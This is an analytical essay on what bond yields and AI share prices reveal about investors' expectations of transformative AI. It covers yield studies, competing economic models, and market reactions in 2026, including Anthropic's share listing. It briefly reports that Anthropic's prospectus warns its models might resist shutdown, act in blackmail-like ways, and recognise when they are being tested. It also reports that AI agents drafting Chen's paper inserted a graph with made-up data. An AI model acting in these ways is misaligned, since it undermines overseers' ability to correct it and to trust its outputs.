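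The 2025 version predicted unusually large changes in yields around releases, some up and some down, because investors would be learning something important. Instead, the changes were of ordinary size, but yields fell more often than chance would suggest. The bond market therefore did not react to a typical model release as it would to dramatic news. Releases from 2026 onwards would provide a much cleaner test if economists fixed the method before looking at the yields.

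### What investors may have changed their minds about

Suppose the releases did cause the falls. In the formula derived earlier for the real interest rate, r ≈ ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ², a fall could mean a lower chance of extinction (δ), lower expected growth (μ) or more uncertainty about growth (σ). Andrews and Farboodi build a similar model and apply it to the real rates that investors can lock in today for loans starting in ten years, since AI may take time to affect the economy.

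These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. Only about 1% of the fake sets produced a larger fall. The fall was nearly the same for loans of all lengths. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered rates more for longer loans, so it seems to explain very little of the fall.

If growth expectations did not change, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points per release. "Extreme" covers both extinction and plenty so great that money no longer matters, because both affect yields in the same way in the model. If this chance did not change, expected yearly growth must have fallen by 0.049 points, assuming γ is 2. Both could also have changed. For example, if the chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.2 points and investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.05 points, yields would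 still have fallen by about 0.1 points.

The change per release is small, but over 30 releases expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, more than half of the 2.5% a year that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors in November 2022 would have had to put that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least about 59% over 30 years. Nothing in the ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 suggests that they believed this.

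Multiplying by 30 probably exaggerates the totals, because overlapping windows count some movements more than once. Even so, Andrews and Farboodi call the sizes surprisingly large, and they consider some of the model's assumptions implausible. For example, the model assumes complete markets, in which people can insure against every risk, including losing their jobs to AI. It also treats growth and extreme outcomes as independent, although a more powerful AI would presumably make both more likely.

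Andrews and Farboodi use TIPS to test whether a lower chance of extreme outcomes could fully explain the changes in yields. A change in that chance should not affect the price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to an inflation-linked one with the same maturity. But ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS around the releases. The change was marginally significant starting at nine-year maturities and clearer at longer ones. Investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, and the direction of the change suggests that they expected less inflation in the long run.

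However, lower expected inflation would raise the price of ordinary Treasuries without affecting TIPS. The price ratio therefore can't rule out that a lower chance of extreme outcomes caused the whole fall in *real* yields, and that lower expected inflation caused an additional fall in ordinary Treasury yields.

In September 2025, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's paper "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" and answered the title's question with "No". In 2026, Andrews and Farboodi drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if investors thought AI would have little effect on the wider economy, its progress should not move government bond prices. Investors could take AI very seriously and still expect it to make most people poorer.

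Falling yields may not mean pessimism about growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) doubt that they do. Other economists have built models in which the same news both raises expected growth and lowers the yield on safe bonds.

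## Models in which good AI news lowers yields and raises AI share prices

An economy can grow quickly while many of the people in it become poorer. If those people set the price of government bonds, as in Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, good news about AI could lower yields even though investors expect faster growth.

When AI automates most human labour in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The risk premium on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. A Blockworks newsletter explains that people who depend on wages and cannot buy risky assets rush to put savings into safe ones, which pushes the safe rate down.

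For such a worker, displacement is a survivable disaster, even if total output booms. With γ (aversion to uneven consumption) at 2, a 1% yearly chance of losing half her income would lower the interest rate she will accept by about three percentage points. Shareholders expect to become richer and would like to borrow from her, which pushes the rate back up. But they would have to repay her even if AI disappointed and their shares collapsed, which presumably limits how much they borrow.

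In Maresca's model, yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. He therefore advises caution about using bond yields to infer whether investors expect transformative AI. His model explains a calm bond market better than the falls in yields around AI releases. Long-term real rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the average release, and thirty falls of that size would total about 3 percentage points, which is not a small fall. The model also requires bond prices to depend on people who own no shares, but many of the funds that trade large amounts of Treasuries own both shares and bonds.

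### Rich households that save more

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, also predicts lower interest rates in the long run, but because of the rich. Workers in his model spend their wages and own nothing. Capitalists own the machines and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of it as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

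r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is the capitalists' impatience, W is their wealth and θ is how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI then doubles their wealth, the rate falls to about 1.3%. Wages rise too, although workers receive a smaller share of total income, so a low interest rate in this model is compatible with nearly everyone becoming richer.

The interest rate rises before it falls, however. Investors who expect high returns bid up AI shares, and companies respond by building more data centres. This investment increases the demand for savings and pushes the rate up. Eventually investors learn that they were too optimistic, and share prices drop. If companies have built enough data centres by then, these remain in use and the economy settles at the lower rate. Otherwise, the economy returns to its starting point.

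Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero for the simpler idea that good AI news makes the rich richer, so they save more and yields fall. They last revised their paper a week before this version of his, and his earlier abstract puts more emphasis on this extra saving. The newer version is harder to reconcile with the bond data. It implies that real rates are higher during the boom and lower only in the more distant future, but TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the releases that led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner.

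### Safer government debt

The models described so far treat US government bonds as certain to pay. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that owning a 10-year Treasury bond is a large bet on AI, because faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances. Good AI news would then make the debt safer, and investors would accept a lower yield.

The calculations quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026) assume that a 10% rise in output increases tax revenue by about 10.7%. One extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of the debt (roughly, the value of the future budget surpluses that back it) by 108%, and one point less would lower it by 87%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, an even chance of either would raise the value by about 10%. Greater uncertainty about AI could therefore help bondholders even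 if expected growth stayed the same.

These percentages do not translate directly into bond prices, because a bond pays a fixed number of dollars and faster growth helps its owner only by reducing the risk of default or inflation. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give a more modest estimate. If AI added two percentage points to growth for 30 years, US debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to 65%, assuming the same deficits before interest. They think the lower debt could offset 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in yields they expect from faster growth.

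Bond investors seem to care about the government's finances. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that the premium people will pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* reports that yields rise on days with major bills that increase the deficit. But the estimated effect is small. A lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises the 10-year yield by 6.75 basis points. At that rate, a fall of 10 basis points around an AI release would mean that investors expected a lasting reduction in the deficit of about 1.5% of GDP, and a similar fall after the next release would require a further reduction of the same size.

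The price of insurance against a US government default is a more direct test, and it mostly stayed within its normal range around the releases. The insurance that Andrews and Farboodi examined covers only five years, so its price would not reflect a change in the risk of default in 2045. But five-year bond yields also fell around the releases, and a change in default risk big enough to explain that fall should have appeared in the insurance price.

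Perhaps investors fear inflation more than missed payments. Default insurance does not cover losses if a government lets inflation erode its debts, and much of the rise in yields after deficit news comes from higher expected inflation. But less fear of inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell, since TIPS already protect their owners against inflation. Safer debt may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but probably not most of the fall in real yields.

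### New products

New products could make an extra dollar more valuable to people even as they get richer. Suppose AI doubles a man's income, which halves the value of an extra dollar to him if γ is 1. If AI also creates products that make every dollar three times as useful, an extra dollar will be worth one and a half times as much to him as it is today. He would want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

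This is the reasoning behind Nicholas Decker's objection on Marginal Revolution, mentioned earlier, that economic growth is not really one thing. He points out that television sets have become both cheaper and much better. Cheaper sets let people buy more of what they already had, while better ones give them a reason to save some money.

*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case. One commenter replied that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar without reversing it. The cross-country data support this reply. Real yields tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, even though growth in recent decades brought smartphones and new medicines. Rates would fall only if AI delivered an unusually large share of its benefits as new products.

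### Why rates might rise instead

Maresca's earlier model, from 2025, predicts very high interest rates before transformative AI exists. In the model, AI replaces all workers at some unknown date, and whoever owns capital on that date receives the income that workers used to earn. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. Bonds do not count towards this share, so anyone who lends money gives up a chance to get more of the AI labour.

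Suppose $100 of capital earns $3 a year, and there is a 10% chance that AI arrives this year and entitles the capital's owner to AI labour worth $80. The expected benefit of owning the capital is $3 + $8 = $11, so, ignoring risk, nobody would lend $100 at less than about 11%. In Maresca's full model, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households consume less and save more to get ahead of one another, but none succeeds because they all do the same. The extra capital lowers the profit on each machine, but the interest rate stays high.

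His two models differ in an important way: who can buy capital. If everyone can, bonds have to offer a high return to compete with it. If workers can't, they buy bonds and drive down bonds' return.

Bond yields have not behaved as Maresca's 2025 model predicts. One-year Treasury yields fell around the releases that brought forecasts of advanced AI closer, and even 30-year yields were only a little above 5% in September 2026. But Maresca assumes that growth jumps to 30% a year and that households share the AI timelines of Metaculus and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, though he accepts that ordinary households probably do not. The absence of 10% interest rates is therefore good evidence against a widespread race of this kind, but weak evidence about what would happen if more people came to expect transformative AI.

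A more ordinary reason for higher rates is that AI requires a lot of investment. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that an AI boom would create enormous demand for data centres and chips, and that real rates should rise if AI makes capital more productive. Rates could also fall temporarily if companies delay investment. A company that expects much better chips next year may postpone a data centre that it could not easily resell, which would reduce its demand for savings.

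*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, may help reconcile rising yields with the falls around AI releases. It tracks the real rate that investors can lock in for a five-year loan starting in five years. That rate rose by about one percentage point after January 2023. It fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days with major AI releases, so it rose by about two points on all other days together. Spending on data centres could be pushing rates up steadily while news about AI's abilities pushes them down. But the 43 days include many of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so PIMCO's result adds little independent evidence.

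### Faster growth and share values

Good news about growth does not necessarily raise share prices, because it leads investors to expect larger profits but also to discount them more heavily. As the earlier dividend example showed, the discounting has the larger effect if γ is above 1, so prices fall.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, higher profits and heavier discounting offset each other exactly, so the market as a whole is worth 49.5 times yearly consumption with or without AI. They separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to move spending between years, and choose a value for that willingness at which the two effects cancel. A flat stock market around AI releases is therefore compatible with a large change in expected growth. AI companies differ from the market as a whole because their profits could grow much faster than the economy.

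### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI could make AI shares more expensive. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a household that might lose much of its income in a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Much of the gain would go to founders, private companies and companies that don't exist yet, and the household can't buy a share of that gain. But it can buy listed AI shares, which would pay more in a singularity, when the household would need the money.

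In the baseline, a singularity raises total output by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.16 times as much to the household.

AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Since total dividends also grow by half, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large and other dividends 1.2 times as large. Multiplying by the higher value of money shows how much one dollar of today's dividends would be worth to the household after a singularity:

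- AI shares: 3.2 × 3.16 ≈ 10.1
- other shares: 1.2 × 3.16 ≈ 3.8

Even a small chance of a singularity therefore has a big effect on AI share prices. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its dividend. The last two columns assume that a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction | Other shares, 20% extinction |
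|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. If a singularity also has a 20% chance of causing extinction, AI shares cost only 1.7 times as much, because the insurance they provide is useless after extinction.

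Extinction risk normally cancels out in a comparison of two assets that pay on the same date. The risk of an asteroid strike, for example, would reduce the value of AI dividends and other dividends due in the same year by the same proportion. Extinction risk from AI doesn't cancel out in Chen's model because Chen keeps the total chance of a singularity fixed. Raising the extinction risk from zero to 20% therefore turns some survivable singularities into fatal ones, so a household that survives is less likely to need the insurance.

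Chen's assumptions also imply lower yields on safe bonds, since the household wants money after a singularity. With no extinction risk, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the safe interest rate by about two percentage points. Raising that chance from 0.5% to 0.55% would lower the rate by about 0.1 points, similar to the fall in yields around the average AI release. Based on the table, it would also raise AI shares by about 5%. Nvidia's shares did not clearly outperform their usual trend around the releases, but a 5% gain over several weeks would be hard to tell apart from their ordinary movements.

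The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak support because the NASDAQ contains many companies that have little to do with AI, and because faster profit growth explains part of the difference.

AI agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote most of this paper, including the model and proofs. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. The agents also had to fix mistakes, including an opening graph with made-up data. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen reports that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. It claims that sufficiently cautious households would block AI development that benefits society overall, because they cannot insure against displacement. Chen says this holds only without extinction risk.

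This error does not affect the table, and the figures for other shares are easy to check. The household values a benefit next year at 0.96 of the same benefit now. Normal growth of 2% multiplies dividends by 1.02 and, with γ at 4, multiplies the value of a dollar by 1.02^(−4). For a 1% chance and no extinction risk, next year's dividend is worth 0.96 × 1.02^(−3) × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.8) ≈ 0.93 times this year's. Each later dividend is worth 0.93 times the one before, so the price is 0.93 / (1 − 0.93) ≈ 13.3 times this year's dividend.

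A more serious objection is that the people who set share prices might not become poorer. If wealthy investors expect to gain from a singularity, AI shares would pay most when those investors least need the money, so they would want a discount. Chen's model also implies that redistribution would reduce the premium on AI shares, because households would have less need for the shares as insurance if the government promised to tax the winners and compensate displaced workers.

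### What spending on data centres implies

Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies forecast about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Unless these companies are knowingly wasting money, they must expect AI to be productive enough to justify the investment.

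If a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year and their 2022 spending only replaced what wore out, they owned about $620 billion of equipment that year. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 totals about $2,450 billion, enough to replace what wears out and leave them with about 2.7 times as much equipment. In the model, companies want that much equipment only if productivity in the AI sector has also risen by a factor of 2.7.

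The AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom, so the boom's direct effect is to make the economy about 5% larger by 2030, or to add 0.8 percentage points to growth each year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected a similar increase if AI progressed rapidly. Companies can therefore justify enormous spending without believing that AI will transform the whole economy.

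For their larger forecasts, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty. Spending data support the first jump but do not support this figure in the same way. After 2030, they assume a 4% yearly chance, based on the low dividend yield of the S&P 500. The table shows the growth that AI adds, followed by the safe interest rate and the equity premium if risk aversion is 3.

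| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom at all | – | – | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 4.18% | 1.00% |

In the most extreme case, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. People want to save less because they expect to be richer, but uncertainty about further jumps makes them save more. If the AI sector eventually became almost the whole economy, the equity premium would reach 3.53% and the safe rate would be 4.16%. In this model, investors demand a higher return on shares because shares do best when everyone is already rich. Chen assumes the opposite.

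Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could also be a mistake, because managers may be too optimistic or each company may be building for a market that only one can win. If so, the $2,450 billion reflects managers' hopes, and the economy may grow much less than they expect.

### Prices that would tell the accounts apart

Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones. This would fit the accounts based on inequality if open models spread the gains more widely. The account based on new products doesn't obviously explain the difference, since open models can help create new products too. The price of default insurance stayed flat, which counts against the account in which debt becomes safer. Lustig's slides of May 2026 suggest also testing that account by how the debt's yield moves in a market panic, when investors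 flee into safe debt and its yield falls, while the yield on risky debt rises.

| Account | Safe real yields after good AI news | AI shares after good AI news | What would favour this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers save (Maresca, 2026) | Slightly lower at all maturities | Unclear, since investors demand a higher return | Yields fall most after news that threatens wages |
| The rich save more (Caballero) | Higher during the boom, lower in the long run | Rise, then fall back | Short-term real rates rise while rates for loans starting decades ahead fall |
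| Safer debt (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | Little change in truly safe rates, but lower Treasury yields | Rise along with Treasury prices | Default insurance gets cheaper and Treasury yields fall relative to those of strong companies |
| New products (Decker) | Lower | Unclear | Yields on all equally safe bonds fall, with no change in default insurance |
| Race to own capital (Maresca, 2025) | Much higher, even at one year | Rise relative to profits | One-year interest rates climb well above the profit rate on capital |
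| Investment demand (Cowen) | Higher | Unclear | Real yields jump when companies announce more spending on data centres |
| Insurance against displacement (Chen) | Lower | Rise more than other shares | AI shares fall when a government promises to compensate displaced workers |
| Productivity jumps (Wachter and Wachter) | Slightly higher | Rise relative to other shares, with the whole market unchanged relative to consumption | Safe rates and the equity premium rise together |

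## How share prices moved on AI warnings in 2026

Shares in the cybersecurity software company CrowdStrike fell by more than 9% on 23 February 2026, after an essay imagined AI causing mass unemployment. Investors seem to have worried that AI would replace software companies. The shares rose by 14% on 14 September, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown because AI was becoming dangerous. This time investors seem to have expected companies to spend less on building AI and more on defending themselves against it.

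### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's essay *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as an investment memo from June 2028, though the small research firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend some of the savings on more AI. The workers have less to spend, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. By June 2028, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

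The essay is about displacement, not loss of control over AI. In its scenario, the technology works extremely well, and Nvidia still reports record revenue while much of the economy shrinks. The essay names companies that would suffer. AI agents find cheaper deliveries than DoorDash offers and avoid the card fees that American Express depends on. ServiceNow, which charges for its software per user, loses revenue when its customers lay off staff.

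On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the S&P 500 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Small (2026) reports in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that the software firms Datadog, Zscaler and CrowdStrike each fell more than 9%, and that IBM fell 13%, which The Edge Singapore called its worst plunge in 25 years.

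Economists and journalists disagreed about how much of this the essay caused. Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay "may have played a role" but that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. According to TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's fight to preserve his tariffs.

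Tariffs are a poor explanation for which shares held up and which fell. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* reports that only 27% of shares rose, and that retailers, drug makers and Apple were the safe havens, while software, payment and delivery companies fell hard. Apple and most retailers import much of what they sell, so a tariff scare should have hurt them more than American Express. Fear of AI therefore probably explains much of the difference between companies, even if tariffs explain part of the fall in the indexes.

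It is still strange that the essay moved prices at all, because it contained almost no new facts. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Helen Jewell, a chief investment officer at the fund manager BlackRock, said that a market that moves 3% on a blog "is a market that does not know", according to The Business Times' *AI has driven investors to hallucinations*. (The main indexes fell by less than 3% that Monday, so she may have had a longer period or a narrower group of shares in mind.)

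If Jewell is right, neither the price before the essay nor the price after it is a good estimate of the risk of displacement, because investors had no settled view and a vivid story was enough to change their minds. But some may have sold without believing the story, because they expected others to sell. Software shares had already fallen a long way, and The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) treated the episode mainly as a sign that investors were nervous.

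Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) makes four main points:

- Job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and the share of people using AI at work every day was surprisingly stable.
- New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the technology itself keeps improving.
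- Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use today. Its price would rise, and for some tasks people would remain cheaper.
- If the economy produces more, somebody must be buying the extra output. Total demand therefore can't collapse while measured output rises.

The last point is a good answer to what Citrini Research calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in official statistics but never circulates through the economy. It is a weaker argument against selling DoorDash shares, because total demand could hold up even if spending moved from restaurant meals to data centres and DoorDash lost its customers. The evidence on jobs also covers only early 2026, whereas most of the damage in the story happens in 2027 and 2028. The argument about computing power seems stronger, though it depends on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

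### The warnings of September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety.

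American markets reopened on Monday 14 September. The early prices below come from The Straits Times and the closing prices from Hindustan Times.

| | Early trading | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | −6% | −5.9% |
| Meta | down more than 1.4% | up 2% or more |
| Nasdaq 100 (early), Nasdaq Composite (close) | −1.7% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | – | −0.5% |
| CrowdStrike | – | +14% |

By the close, Microsoft and Alphabet had gained 2% or more and software companies were among the best performers in the S&P 500, although early prices had suggested that investors were selling AI shares in general. Suppliers of AI hardware stayed down. Corning, Teradyne and Coherent each lost at least 12%, and the chip index had its worst day since July.

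President Trump may have helped some shares recover. Mid-morning he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and in the afternoon he told Nvidia's chief executive by phone, in front of an audience, "It's all a hoax." But chip shares barely moved after their early fall, and they should have recovered too if he had convinced investors there would be no slowdown.

A slowdown in spending explains the pattern better. Wachter and Wachter report that five large technology companies planned to invest about $755 billion in 2026. If they cut this by a tenth, they would keep about $75 billion, and chipmakers, builders and other suppliers would lose that much in sales. The technology companies' shares should then rise while the suppliers' shares fall. The technology companies might gain less than this, because they have signed long contracts. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank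 Swissquote, pointed out that "leases, debt and power commitments remain" even if demand for computing power grows more slowly.

Security companies had an obvious reason to rise, since Amodei had just warned that AI agents might take over the internet. A slowdown would also give ordinary software companies more time before AI could replace their products. ServiceNow, one of the companies in Citrini Research's story, rose sharply that day. Much of the September rise in software shares came from an easing of the fear that had pushed them down in February.

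If investors had changed only their estimate of the chance that everyone would soon die, raising it by half a percentage point, every share would have lost about half a percent of its value. The S&P 500 fell by about that much, so a small increase in fear of extinction could have contributed to its fall. But that fear cannot explain why chip shares fell by 5.9% while Alphabet rose, because extinction risk gives investors no reason to swap one share for another.

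### Treasuries and gold

The prospect of a survivable disaster, such as AI agents crippling the internet, should have made investors want safe assets, but gold held steady. US government bonds usually gain on bad news, but they stayed near their weakest level in decades, according to the Financial Times columnist Katie Martin. She concluded that investors fear budget deficits more than rogue AI.

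The ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose above 5% that Monday. Extinction risk should push the yield up, but investors had more mundane reasons to sell bonds. Brent crude oil reached about $106 a barrel after a Saudi pipeline closed, and futures prices implied a more than 90% chance of an interest-rate increase that Wednesday.

In these conditions, even a large change of opinion about extinction could have had no noticeable effect on prices. If the weekend's warnings had led investors to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or about 3 points over 30 years, yields would have risen by only about 10 basis points. The steady gold price is better evidence that investors did not suddenly come to fear a survivable disaster, although rising interest rates could have offset some buying by making gold, which pays no interest, less attractive.

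### Why one day's prices are hard to read

Prices change only when investors learn something they did not expect. By September 2026, anyone who followed AI knew that some of its developers thought it could kill everyone. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause, and Coxon had resigned several days before Amodei's essay. The surprise on 12 September was probably that rival companies agreed on a slowdown. That may be why prices responded more clearly to the prospect of a slowdown than to the danger.

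The size of the fall also reflects both how likely investors thought a slowdown was and how much they thought it would hurt chip shares. A fall of about 6% could mean that they had come to see a 15% chance of a slowdown that would cut the shares' value by 40%, or a 60% chance of one that would cut it by 10%. In the first case, investors would think the companies were probably bluffing, and in the second, that the companies probably meant it but little would change.

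Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Deutsche Bank thought it unlikely because companies and countries were competing so intensely. Giuseppe Sette of Reflexivity, which uses AI to analyse investments, expected no major slowdown "with China in the race" and called any fall in AI shares a buying opportunity. Others used the news to take profits. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, said that investors looking for a reason to sell "got a good one over the weekend". Even after Monday's fall, the chip index was 84% higher than a year earlier.

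Investors who took the warnings seriously might also have expected them to lead to better safety measures. Hogan thought they would probably bring the industry "to a better place for safety". Members of Congress had proposed a "kill switch" for dangerous AI and federal checks on new models, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026), but the president was calling the subject a hoax. If enough investors agreed with Hogan, a small fall in share prices could reflect both greater awareness of the danger and greater confidence that someone would deal with it.

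Martin argues more broadly that investors are calm because, since the 2008 financial crisis, they have learned to expect central banks and governments to step in whenever risky assets fall. That expectation makes some sense for a crash or an expensive cyberattack. Central banks could not help after human extinction, but selling shares beforehand would not protect investors from it either.

By 18 September the S&P 500 was still 11% higher than at the start of the year. Martin challenged her readers to find the moment on a chart of the index when some of the world's richest people revealed that they might have built weapons of mass destruction by accident.

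### What investors said about catastrophe

Most of the people journalists quoted had a financial interest in the answer. Rating agencies earn fees from companies that borrow, research firms sell to investors, and fund managers already own AI shares. Their remarks are useful mainly as evidence of how they justify what they do.

On 10 September, before Amodei's essay, Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said "No" and explained that whether a company might end civilisation does not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger was good for AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. He added that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow" (the meetings with investors before a company first sells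 shares to the public).

Singh's argument works for cyberattacks because customers can pay to reduce that danger, and the 14% gain in CrowdStrike's shares fits it well. It works badly for extinction, since a danger that kills the customers creates no revenue. Paul Kedrosky said that talk of doom might also lead the White House to take a stake in the companies and dilute other shareholders, a drawback that Singh left out.

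Fund managers told Martin that the warnings were a strange kind of marketing, in which OpenAI and Anthropic compete to have the most dangerous model, or an excuse to buy time until the companies find a way to make money. Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and as cover for slowing growth.

Anthropic's later accounts fit Burry's theory poorly. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months. Revenue from July to September was therefore about $17 billion, more than in the whole first half. A company growing this fast had little need for an excuse, though growth may have been slower than some investors hoped.

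The marketing theory is harder to test because a warning can be sincere and still help sales. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes this point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies worth trillions need to be selling something immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Even if investors accept this argument, it does not show that the danger is invented.

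Martin adds her own explanation, that the risk may be real but nobody can hedge it. She also thinks no fund manager wants to give up shares for fear of robots that might never come, only to be left with government bonds that existing budget deficits are eroding. A manager with this view would hold the same portfolio as one who believes the warnings are marketing, so the portfolio doesn't reveal which view a manager holds.

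### Anthropic sells its shares

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, and Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, so they are harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay is. But its shares were not listed on any exchange, so they had no public price that could fall. Until November, investors who wanted to bet on or against the leading AI developers mostly had to trade shares in the developers' suppliers, customers and backers. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo on 14 September.

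Anthropic gave them a more direct way to do so. Reuters had seen a draft of its prospectus by late September, and the company published the document on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, used 38 pages for its risks. Anthropic warns that its models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. In the draft, it also admits that models may realise when researchers are testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

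A prospectus lists risks without giving their probabilities, and companies have a legal reason to include every risk, since investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The wording also presents harm to the world as harm to shareholders. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes passages saying that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI might lead to public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

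The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic does not plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The filing also includes a more concrete admission, that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be so large that Anthropic could not get insurance, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders would survive such a disaster but lose money, so this risk should lower the price they are willing to pay.

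Investors offered to buy more than $500 billion of Anthropic shares, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share. It sold 980 million shares at $83, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

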